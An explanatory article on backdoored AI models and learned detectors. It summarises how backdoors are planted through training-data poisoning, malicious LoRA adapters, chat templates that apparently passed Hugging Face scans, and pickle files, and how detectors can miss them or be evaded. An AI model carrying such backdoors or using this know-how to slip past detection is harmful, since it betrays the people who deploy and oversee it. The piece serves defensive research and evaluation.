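# Learned detectors of backdoored AI models, and why relying on one can create false confidence

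## What is a backdoored model, and where does a detector stand in the supply chain?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a patch of pixels, a style of writing or a topic. Without it, a backdoored model does its job about as well as a clean one. In the classic demonstration, from 2017, an image classifier worked normally on ordinary pictures but misread stop signs that had a small visual mark on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first backdoor attack on image classifiers.

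Their report concludes TrojAI, a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme focused on inspecting finished models, because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. One way to inspect a model is to use a second AI system called a learned detector. This is a classifier trained on examples of clean and backdoored models to predict which kind a new model is.

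### One model's route to a product

A developer might train a language model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone may run it, alter it and pass it on.

The first opportunity to tamper with a language model comes before its weights exist, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, up to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.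 One hundred documents were too few to plant it, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents gave a poisoning rate of only 0.00016%, which is the share of training data that the attacker has altered or added. Success depended on the number of malicious documents and hardly at all on their share, so a very large training set is little protection in itself. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

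Next, someone fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Outside contractors often supply those examples, and any contractor could slip in bad ones. Souly and colleagues found that at this stage too, an attack's success depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the data. The person fine-tuning the model may also be the attacker, who then controls the whole process.

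A third party may then publish an adapter, a small file of weight changes that users add to the base model instead of replacing it. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), users can download and apply these files immediately, without institutional review, and backdoors are hard to spot by inspecting the weights. A malicious adapter also leaves the base model unchanged, so a company can't detect the adapter's backdoor by confirming that the base model is genuine.

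All these files are shared on public hubs. The largest is Hugging Face, where Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Anyone can download a respected model, plant a backdoor by fine-tuning and upload the result under a similar name. Other users repackage models in compressed form and include a chat template, a short script that formats the conversation before the model receives it. An attacker can hide a backdoor in that script, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that such templates got past the automated scans on Hugging Face. A detector that examines only weights would miss this kind of backdoor because it is in the template.

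The chain can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces one IBM model to 146 descendants over five generations, and each generation can bring in another person the final user has to trust.

The last link is the company that builds the model into a product. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of at least one open-source project, and traced 419 fine-tuned descendants and more than 1,200 deployed applications. None of the recurring code patterns they found around these models included a step that checked where a model came from. The flags were for dangerous code, altered network designs and unsafe operations, so the figures show how far a suspect model can spread, but not how many models have backdoors in their weights.

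Nobody has a good estimate of how common backdoored models are. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not then appearing in the wild, and that tests on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack. But those tests used TrojAI's own detection methods, so they would have missed any backdoor those methods can't detect.

### A classifier that misreads one sentence

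In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) trained a neural network to sort film reviews into positive and negative, using 10,000 reviews, half of each kind. For the backdoored versions, they inserted a bland sentence beginning "I watched this 3D movie" into some of the negative reviews and changed their labels to positive. The network learned to sort reviews, but also to label reviews containing that sentence as positive.

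With 100 altered reviews, the poisoning rate was 1%. Dai and Chen tested the backdoor by adding the trigger sentence to 300 test reviews and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share the network now called positive. The rate was 95.47% for a fifteen-word trigger and 81.96% for a five-word trigger at the same poisoning rate. Halving the number of altered reviews lowered the shorter trigger's success rate to 57.52%. "Backdoored" therefore covers models that misbehave almost every time the trigger appears as well as models that do so about half the time.

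An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the backdoor. On 10,000 unaltered test reviews, the clean network scored 84.50% and the network with the fifteen-word trigger scored 84.37%, a difference of thirteen reviews. Dai and Chen tried eighteen combinations of trigger length and poisoning rate, and the backdoored networks all scored between 83.49% and 84.43%. None of these scores would give a customer reason for suspicion, particularly since customers don't usually have a clean version of the same model for comparison.

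An accuracy test samples the inputs people expect, and the attacker picks a trigger that those inputs do not contain. Testing on more ordinary reviews would measure ordinary accuracy more precisely but still leave the trigger out. A tester cannot try every phrase either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of five words. Microsoft has found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behaviour too, so the search is somewhat easier than that number suggests. The tester must still recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish and much harder if it gives a slightly biased answer.

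### Malicious code and malicious weights

A model arrives as weights plus the code that runs them, as Microsoft points out, and an attacker can tamper with either. Companies already scan downloaded files for malware, but those scans don't necessarily cover backdoors.

The older problem is malicious code in the model file. Many model files use a format called pickle, which holds instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Loading the file carries out those instructions, so an attacker who adds a command can run it on the user's machine before the model is used. Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It also lists the outside functions that a pickle file would call, though this check is not foolproof, according to its *Pickle Scanning* page.

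*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them. Hugging Face had given 8,859 of the files a valid label: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Even in this better-understood field, the tools make many mistakes. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses for these files, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in the same study.

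A newer format, safetensors, stores the numbers without any instructions, which prevents this kind of attack. That makes a file safe to load, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that it does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself. If Dai and Chen's film-review classifier were saved as safetensors, the file would be well-formed and a malware scanner would find no command in it, because the rule about the 3D movie exists only as small differences spread through the same weights that sort ordinary reviews.

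### The checkpoint

The learned detector belongs after the company receives the model file and before it uses the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes someone at this stage who has some correctly labelled examples of the task, does not know the trigger, and wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor. A digital signature may identify the file's publisher, but it cannot reveal what the publisher trained into the model.

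If the company has the model's weights, the detector can work from those, for instance from the average and spread of the weights in each layer. Otherwise it can work from the model's answers to a set of queries. In the TrojAI tests, the detector returned a score between 0 and 1 that estimated the probability that the model carried a backdoor. The company then needs to choose a threshold. It might install any model that scores below 0.5 and either reject the rest or send them to a specialist.

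Two kinds of mistake are possible, and each needs its own measure. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Yan and colleagues tried three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged | Clean models passed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
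|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 57 | 13 | 3 | 67 | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 48 | 22 | 12 | 58 | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 48 | 22 | 0 | 70 | 69% | 0% |

The Meta Classifier is a learned detector. PICCOLO and DBS instead use trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. DBS and the Meta Classifier caught the same number of backdoored models, but DBS also flagged twelve clean ones, which a company using it would have rejected or investigated. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a detector that flagged every model would have a detection rate of 100%. Small tests also leave these rates uncertain. A detector with no false alarms among 70 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 4%.

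A detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate both depend on the score threshold above which it flags a model. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the backdoored models and raises one false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm, while lowering it to 0.35 catches all three backdoored models but keeps the false alarm.

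AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. The example has nine such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the clean model scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

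TrojAI's organisers at first ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers very heavily. Competing teams spent much of their time adjusting the size of their probabilities, for example by never reporting a value close to 0 or 1. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme switched to AUROC to reward telling clean and backdoored models apart. However, AUROC does not show where to set the threshold, which a company needs to decide whether to install or reject a model.

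AUROC also depends on which models are in the test. For TrojAI, a team at NIST, the US standards agency, led the construction of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors of types the team had chosen. Good results on this collection are evidence that a detector works on models of those types. But the model a company needs to check comes from somebody else, who may have used a different trigger, training method or goal, or may have planted nothing, so it is unclear how well the detector's test results apply to that model.

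## How does a learned detector decide that a model is backdoored?

To train a learned detector, its builders need many models that they know to be clean or backdoored. Nobody has a large collection of real backdoored models, so the builders have to make their own.

### The recipe

Suppose a company wants to check whether a model that recognises handwritten digits has a backdoor. It first trains many small digit classifiers, half on clean images and half on data containing triggers it chose. Researchers call these shadow models because they stand in for the model under suspicion. Since the company made them, it can label each one correctly, with 0 for clean and 1 for backdoored.

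It then turns each shadow model into a list of numbers, called features, with the same length and order for every model. The list might hold the model's answers to ten fixed images, or the average weight in each layer. The detector will miss any backdoor that leaves these numbers unchanged, however good the later steps are.

Next the company fits a classifier to the features. In general form, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

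minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> L( h<sub>θ</sub>(φ(f<sub>i</sub>)), b<sub>i</sub> ), where L(p, b) = −b log p − (1 − b) log(1 − p).

Here f<sub>i</sub> is one of the N shadow models, φ(f<sub>i</sub>) is its list of features and b<sub>i</sub> is its label. The classifier h<sub>θ</sub> uses the features to estimate the probability p, between 0 and 1, that the model is backdoored. The loss L measures how wrong that estimate is. For a backdoored shadow model, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so the models that the classifier currently gets badly wrong have the most influence on the fit.

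The company still needs a threshold, which it can choose using the detector's scores on shadow models that it kept out of training. One common rule picks the threshold with the largest gap between detection rate and false alarm rate. This gap, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The rule gives a percentage point of missed backdoors the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, which may not suit a company that fears one much more than the other.

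To check an unknown model, the company computes the same features, feeds them to the classifier and compares the score with the threshold. It does not need to find the trigger. A high score means that the model resembles the backdoored shadow models more than the clean ones on the measured features.

### Answers to tuned queries

One way to get features is to give every model the same inputs and record the outputs. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detector of this kind called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). It needs only the probabilities that the suspect model gives to each possible answer, not the model's weights.

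The shadow models had to cover attacks that the defender could not predict, so Xu and colleagues drew the attacks at random. They described a trigger by a formula that turns a clean input x into an altered input x′:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x).

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. When α = 0, the pattern replaces whatever was underneath, like a sticker. When m = 1 everywhere and α is close to 1, the pattern lies faintly over the whole input. For each backdoored shadow model, the program picked a new mask, pattern, transparency and target answer, and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

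For each task they trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean shadow models. The defender in their experiments had only 2% as much data as the original training set, so the shadow models were often inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clean shadow models averaged 39% accuracy, against 61% for the clean models the detector would have to judge. Weak shadow models turned out to be good enough, since they only have to show the difference that a backdoor makes.

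The questions were the cleverer part of the design. Backdoored models behave like clean ones on most inputs, so ten randomly chosen inputs may reveal little. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the inputs together with the classifier:

minimise over θ and x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>10</sub>: (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> L( h<sub>θ</sub>(f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>), …, f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>10</sub>)), b<sub>i</sub> ).

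The ten inputs begin as random noise. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the loss, then adjusts the pixels to lower it. This calculation runs backwards through the shadow models, whose insides the defender can see. For a task with ten classes, the answers to the ten inputs form a list of 100 numbers, which goes into a small two-layer neural network.

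MNTD was tested on images, spoken commands, electricity-meter records and film reviews. Some attacks replaced part of the input, and others, used on everything except the reviews, blended a faint pattern into all of it. Over nine combinations of task and attack, the AUROC averaged 0.97, with a low of 0.89 on film reviews. Training the shadow models for the digit task took about 14 hours on one graphics card, after which checking a model took less than 3 milliseconds.

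The detector also did well on backdoors unlike those in its shadow models. Each shadow backdoor sent every triggered input to a single target answer. Xu and colleagues tried backdoors in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one (a 3 becomes a 4), and the AUROC stayed above 0.98 on all three tasks. It was between 0.93 and 1.00 on image models whose backdoors were added by altering the finished model rather than its original training data. It fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 on network designs absent from the shadow set, in a test that also used fewer shadow models.

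The detector needed backdoored examples in its training. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on clean shadow models alone, which flagged anything unusual. It was nearly perfect on the electricity records but no better than guessing on the film reviews and one of the digit tests. Being unusual is evidently not the same as being backdoored, and a detector needs labelled examples of both clean and backdoored models to tell the difference.

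MNTD can catch a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the model's answers to ten fixed inputs in roughly the way that the shadow backdoors did. The tuned inputs don't need to contain the real trigger, because planting a backdoor can also change how the model answers other odd-looking inputs, and with simple attacks on small classifiers it usually does. An attacker with full access to the detector can train the model to avoid these side effects.

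Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), developed nearly the same method for image classifiers. They also optimised a handful of images together with a classifier that takes the model's outputs as input, and they added a penalty that keeps neighbouring pixels similar. Their shadow backdoors covered a narrower range than those of Xu and colleagues. Each used one of 20 small patches, 5 or 7 pixels wide, to make the model classify images of one chosen class as another. The researchers used ten patches to train the detector and the other ten to test it. By default, half of the images in the poisoned training data carried the trigger, which is a very high proportion.

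To see whether the tuning mattered, they also tried a detector that reads the answers to random noise:

| Task | Models trained | AUROC, 10 random-noise images | AUROC, 10 tuned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,800 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like network | 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like network | 2,000 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
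| Photographs, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model counts include the ones held back for testing. On digits, even random noise does fairly well, so a high score there is weak evidence that a detector works. On the harder tasks, nearly all the useful information comes from tuning.

Kolouri and colleagues offer an explanation of why the method works. An image classifier of this type recognises combinations of features largely regardless of where they appear in the picture, and a backdoored one has learned to treat the trigger as a key feature of some class. Optimisation turns each tuned image into a collage of many trigger-like scraps, and a backdoored model is likely to react to at least one of them. If this is right, the method can detect a backdoor only when its trigger is a compact local pattern somewhat similar to the training patches. Even changing the patch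 size between training and testing lowered the AUROC to about 0.8 on traffic signs.

### Statistics of the weights

A defender who has the model file can examine its weights directly, without querying the model. The simplest features are summary statistics for each layer. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI team that computed the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of the weights, along with several measures of the overall size and structure of each weight matrix. The team fed these to standard classifiers such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. TrojAI's organisers supplied the labelled models, so the team did not have to train its own.

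This low-compute method had an AUROC of 0.99 on a round of malware classifiers and on one of game-playing agents, and 0.95 on a round of language models, but only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 on a later malware round. When the team increased the size of the model while keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection got worse. A backdoor in a small network needs large changes to individual weights, whereas a big network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues caution that bigger models also produce more features, which require more training examples, so size may not be the only cause.

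A learned detector can use patterns across a model's layers that are lost in an average. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, as one might expect if they must react strongly to a small trigger. They used models from a TrojAI image round and measured weight size with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights. The norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so heavily that the average norm predicted the label no better than chance. A random forest given each layer's norm separately was right 64% of the time, which shows that the pattern across layers contained some information about the label, though nobody had a good theory of why.

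One theory applies to backdoors whose trigger sends any input to a single target class. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class, and in most common designs the numbers entering that layer cannot be negative. The model must assign a far wider range of inputs to the target class than to the others, so positive weights build up in that class's row. Another TrojAI team added up each row and ran a statistical test for a single outlier. A backdoor that shifts every class to its neighbour has no single target class, so it should not make any one row stand out.

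Recent work applies the same idea to language-model adapters. A LoRA adapter stores its change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so the file contains the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues compute five statistics of this difference for each of four matrices in the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another. Logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified every unseen test adapter for three families of small language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norms alone perfectly separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, on a single base model with 1.5 billion parameters.

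In all these cases, the backdoor must change the chosen statistics more than clean models ordinarily differ from one another for the detector to catch it. Clean models differ because people train them on different data, for different lengths of time and from different starting points. If the clean models in a test all come from one training script, they differ very little, so even a faint trace of a backdoor will stand out.

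### The weights themselves

Huster and colleagues asked whether the summaries were necessary. Their method, linear weight classification, treats every single weight as a feature and looks for a flat boundary between clean and backdoored models. The classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

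h(T) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·T + c)</sup>).

T is the list of the model's weights, and training sets the coefficients w and the constant c to minimise the same loss as before.

A network may have tens of millions of weights, while the detector's training set may have a hundred models, so Huster and colleagues select weights in two stages. They first rank the layers' weight matrices by how well each one alone separates held-out clean models from backdoored ones, and keep the best 25. Within those, they score each weight by how far its own AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, since a weight that is reliably lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is reliably higher. The final classifier uses the 1,000 best-scoring weights.

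With so many weights to choose from, a detector can select some that separate the training models only by chance. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, a weight unrelated to the backdoor will separate the two groups perfectly about once in 92,000 times, so a network with ten million weights would contain about a hundred such weights by chance. Adding training models quickly removes the problem. Huster and colleagues found that they generally needed about 50 per network design, and many of their classifiers did poorly in a language round where they had only about 23 models per classifier.

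Two further steps prepare the weights. If all the models were fine-tuned from one public model, the method subtracts that model's weights and works on the changes. This needs a reference model that the defender knows or assumes to be clean. If the models instead started from random weights, they have no common starting point to subtract. The units inside a layer also have no natural order, so two networks can do exactly the same thing with their units shuffled. Weight number 5,000 in one network then has no relation to weight number 5,000 in the other.

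The solution is to sort the weights in each matrix from smallest to largest. Position 5,000 then always holds the 5,000th smallest weight, which can be compared across networks, but sorting discards where each weight was. Whether sorting helps depends on the weights the models started from. On traffic-sign classifiers from a 2022 competition, which were trained from random weights, sorting raised the detector's AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90. On fine-tuned vision transformers, it lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81 because the original positions were meaningful.

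On the TrojAI leaderboard, a single configuration without sorting reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.99 on two image rounds, 1.00 and 0.89 on two rounds of game-playing agents, and 0.97 on a language round. Competing methods were often tailored to one round. The training sets for these rounds had between 120 and 288 models. The same configuration had an AUROC of 0.52 on a round of object detectors in which the test models differed from the training models.

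Linear weight classification works only if backdoors shift particular weights, or particular parts of the sorted list, in a consistent direction, and the unknown model's backdoor shifts them the same way. Huster and colleagues suggest that this condition may not hold when a network has far more capacity than its task requires, because the attacker's changes can then be almost anywhere in its weights.

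### A toy detector with two features

Suppose a detector uses only two numbers, the change in a model's last layer (u) and the change in its first layer (v), both measured against a clean reference model. The detector's builder trains four clean shadow models, which have (u, v) values of (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The builder also trains four backdoored models, using an attack that mostly alters the last layer, and these have values of (4, 1), (4, 2), (5, 1) and (5, 2).

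The values of v are the same in both groups, so v is useless for telling them apart, and logistic regression gives it a coefficient of exactly zero. By symmetry the boundary falls halfway between the groups, at u = 3. The groups separate perfectly, so the fit would make the slope as steep as possible. Builders normally add a penalty to prevent this, and we can suppose that the slope comes out at 2. The detector is then

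score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2(u − 3)</sup>).

Clean models at u = 2 score 0.12 and backdoored models at u = 4 score 0.88, so the AUROC is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 on any number of new models made in the same two ways.

Now someone plants a backdoor by a method that works mostly through the first layer, giving (1.5, 6). The detector scores this model 0.05, lower than two of the clean training models. The model's first-layer change is three times as large as any in the training set, but the detector ignores that number. The low score looks like confidence, though the training set had no examples near this point.

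Adding the new attack to the shadow models would fix this particular failure. For example, a boundary at u + v = 4.5 separates all the clean models from all the backdoored ones, old and new. But a backdoored model at (1.5, 1.5) would fall among the clean models, and no boundary drawn on these two features could separate it from them, so the builder would need different features. Real detectors have hundreds or thousands of features, so a backdoor can be detectable in more ways, but far more of the feature space contains no shadow models.

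### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion, the search for an input that sets off a possible backdoor, needs no shadow models at all. The method that set the pattern is Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They use a stamping formula close to that of Xu and colleagues, with transparency left out, but run it in the other direction: the mask m and the pattern Δ are now the unknowns. For a class y<sub>t</sub> that might be the attacker's target, they solve

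minimise over m and Δ: ℓ( y<sub>t</sub>, f(A(x, m, Δ)) ) + λ·|m|, for clean images x.

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ is the image x with the candidate trigger stamped on it, and f is the suspect model. The loss ℓ is small when the model assigns the stamped images to class y<sub>t</sub>. The sum of the mask's values, |m|, measures the trigger's size, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes size. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the model still assigned more than 99% of the stamped images to y<sub>t</sub>. The result is roughly the smallest trigger that makes the model assign nearly every image to that class.

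A big enough patch can fool any classifier. The evidence of a backdoor is that one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, so Wang and colleagues repeat the search for every class and look for an outlier. If five classes need patches of size 80, 90, 100, 110 and 20, the median is 90 and the median distance from it is 10. The class that needs 20 is 70 below the median. Dividing 70 by 10 and by a standard correction of 1.48 gives an anomaly index of about 4.7. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

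The test covered six backdoored image classifiers and a clean version of each. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one was below 2. The search also produced a picture of the suspected trigger, which a learned detector cannot do. For the digit model, the true trigger had size 16 and the recovered one had size 12, in the same corner of the image. For two face-recognition models, the recovered patch was in a different place and far smaller than the real trigger, but it activated the backdoor just as well. The search takes longer when a model has more classes. A full search of a face-recognition model with 1,283 people took 5.2 hours, which a shortcut reduced to 1.3.

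*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) states that the method assumes the attacker's trigger covers a small local area, like a sticker, and works on inputs from any class. If either assumption is false, the method may find no class that stands out. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of about 0.51 to 0.52 on backdoors that shift each class to its neighbour, since every class is then a target. It also did badly on some ordinary patch attacks, scoring 0.54 on small photographs, so the search can fail even when both assumptions hold.

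For a language model, the equivalent assumption is that the trigger is a short phrase that an automated search can find. The search has to swap whole words or word-pieces, because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way pixels can. If the trigger is a writing style or a topic, there may be no short phrase to find.

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially later, as the models grew larger. Weight analysis was much faster and did best on smaller models when the teams had reference models. Trigger inversion can also produce the features for a learned detector. TopoTrigger, a TrojAI method, reconstructs several possible triggers for a model, describes their shape, colour and effect as a list of numbers, and gives that list to a trained classifier. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every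 tenfold increase in the number of training models.

### Distance from a trusted pool

Some backdoors have no patch or phrase to reconstruct. A semantic backdoor responds to a natural kind of input outside the model's job. For example, an attacker might train a classifier of animals and vehicles to call every picture of fruit a horse. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch companies that plant such backdoors in models they train for customers. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer, orders a model, and compares it with models that the authority has trained itself.

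The authority chooses the training data and knows the training recipe, so it can make its own clean versions of the model it has ordered. By default Berta and colleagues train 14 clean models, which differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and 14 backdoored ones. The score of a suspect model f is its typical distance from the clean models g<sub>1</sub>, …, g<sub>14</sub>:

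s(f) = median of d(f, g<sub>1</sub>), …, d(f, g<sub>14</sub>).

The distance d compares the answers that two models give to the same inputs. The most reliable version measured the angle between the two models' raw outputs on each input and used the spread of these angles over all the inputs. The authority sets the threshold that gives the largest Youden's J on its own pool. This is still a learned detector, but it has only one feature and one fitted number, so 28 models are enough, whereas MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns used a thousand or more.

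The choice of inputs matters because a model with a semantic backdoor behaves normally on normal images. Berta and colleagues tried ordinary test images and images that a program generates from the suspect model. The program searches for realistic images that the model confidently assigns to a class they don't resemble. For a model whose horse class secretly included fruit and vegetables, the program produced fruit-like pictures.

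With ordinary test images, the method reached a J of 0.86 on models trained in the usual way, for both of the main image tasks. It reached 1.00 when the authority also asked for adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small deliberate changes to its input. K-Arm, a trigger inversion method that looks for small patches, had a J between −0.07 and 0.36 on the same models. These tests are small, and by the paper's calculation, even a perfect result on 28 models is compatible with a true J of about 0.80. The best inputs varied from task to task. On face recognition, the training images gave the highest J, at 0.71, compared with 0.50 for ordinary test images and 0.07 for specially generated ones.

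In the two-feature example, a distance score catches a backdoored model that the logistic regression missed. The score here is a model's median distance from the clean models, measured as plain distance on the map. Each of the four clean models has a median distance of 1 from the other three, and the nearest backdoored training model has a median distance of 2.6. The threshold is midway between these, at about 1.8. The model at (1.5, 6), which the logistic regression scored as almost certainly clean, has a median distance of 4.5, so it is flagged even though its backdoor is unlike any in the pool. The model at (1.5, 1.5) has a median distance of 0.7 and still passes.

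Measuring distance also catches innocent differences. A clean model at (1.5, 6), perhaps one fine-tuned on unusual data, would be flagged just as quickly. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also flag a provider who merely saved money by training for too few rounds. They accept this because the customer has been cheated in either case. The method can therefore detect a semantic backdoor if the backdoor makes the model's answers differ from those of clean models by more than an honest retraining would. To know how much an honest retraining varies, the authority needs the training data and the recipe, and it must spend roughly a hundred times the cost of training one model. A company that has downloaded a finished model from a public hub often has neither the data nor the recipe.

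## Why can a near-perfect test score hide failures?

In many studies, researchers use the same program to make the shadow models that train a detector and the models that test it. This is narrow validation, which means testing a detector only on attack families or training settings like those it learned from. A high score on such a test shows that the detector can recognise backdoored models made by that program, but a company needs it to recognise those made by unknown attackers.

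### What a held-out test measures

A detector can memorise its training examples, so builders test it on models held out of training, which is a good way to expose memorising. However, the training and test models come from the same program and are split at random. Anything the program does to all its backdoored models and none of its clean ones will appear in both sets, and a detector that relies on it will pass the test.

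The AUROC from such a test estimates how well the detector works on models from that one program, and testing more of those models only makes the estimate more precise. The company needs the AUROC for the models it might download, and the test gives no information about that unless those models are similar to the program's.

Suppose a detector flags 99% of backdoored models that resemble the ones in its test and 10% of the others. If a share w of the backdoored models in circulation resemble the test models, the detector's real detection rate is 0.99w + 0.10(1 − w). That rate is about 90% when w is 0.9, 55% when w is 0.5, and 19% when w is 0.1. The test measures only the 99% rate, and nobody can measure w without a large sample of real backdoored models.

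### Shortcuts a detector can learn

During training, a detector will use any difference between clean and backdoored models that lowers its loss, even one that backdoors don't necessarily cause. One such difference is how far a model's weights are from those of the model it was fine-tuned from. Suppose a company makes all its shadow models by fine-tuning the same public model. For the backdoored ones, it adds altered examples to the usual training data, so training takes longer and the weights move further from the public model's. If the clean models are at distances of 6, 7 and 8 and the backdoored ones at 10, 11 and 12, a detector that flags everything beyond 9 has an AUROC of 1.0 on these models and on any number of new ones made the same way.

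Now the company checks eight models from strangers. The four clean ones lie at 5, 7, 13 and 16, a wide spread because people fine-tune for many purposes and for very different lengths of time. The four backdoored ones lie at 6, 8, 11 and 12. The detector had learned to measure how much fine-tuning a model had received, so it flags two models in each group. Its AUROC is 7/16, or about 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

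TrojAI's organisers tried to avoid this shortcut by training models from random starting weights whenever they could. Reese and colleagues explain that repeated fine-tuning from one source tends to produce models with similar weights, which makes detection significantly easier. The organisers still fine-tuned existing models for object detectors and large language models, because training those from scratch would have cost too much.

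Linear weight classification, which treats individual weights as features, can score much higher on models that share a common source. On three types of image classifier that began as public models, the version that leaves the weights in their original order had AUROCs of 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00. On networks that began from random weights, it scored 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.71 for ten classes of small photographs, but 1.00 for a hundred classes. Sorting the weights raised the digit score to 0.87 and the ten-class score to 1.00, so these networks did contain traces of their backdoors. The tasks differ between the two groups, so the common source may not explain the whole gap. Still, a detector's score on fine-tuned copies of one model is weak evidence about models with other histories.

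A detector can also pick up traces of one fine-tuning method. In an early TrojAI round on large language models, the organisers planted backdoors by training each model to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase. They trained the models so heavily on these triggers that the models memorised them. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" completed the phrase when given only "mercury", although those words rarely follow it in ordinary text. Reese and colleagues found that this made the backdoors very easy to detect. The organisers then changed their method so that a trigger altered the meaning of the model's answer instead of producing a set string. A detector that looks for memorised phrases would do very well in the earlier round but miss a backdoor made with a method that leaves no such phrase behind.

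Detectors can also mistake a clean model for a backdoored one if it often misclassifies one kind of input. These false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. The organisers responded by requiring high accuracy from their models and training them to resist inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. This made it harder for a detector to score well just by finding error-prone models, but it also made the clean models in the test less error-prone than many on a public hub.

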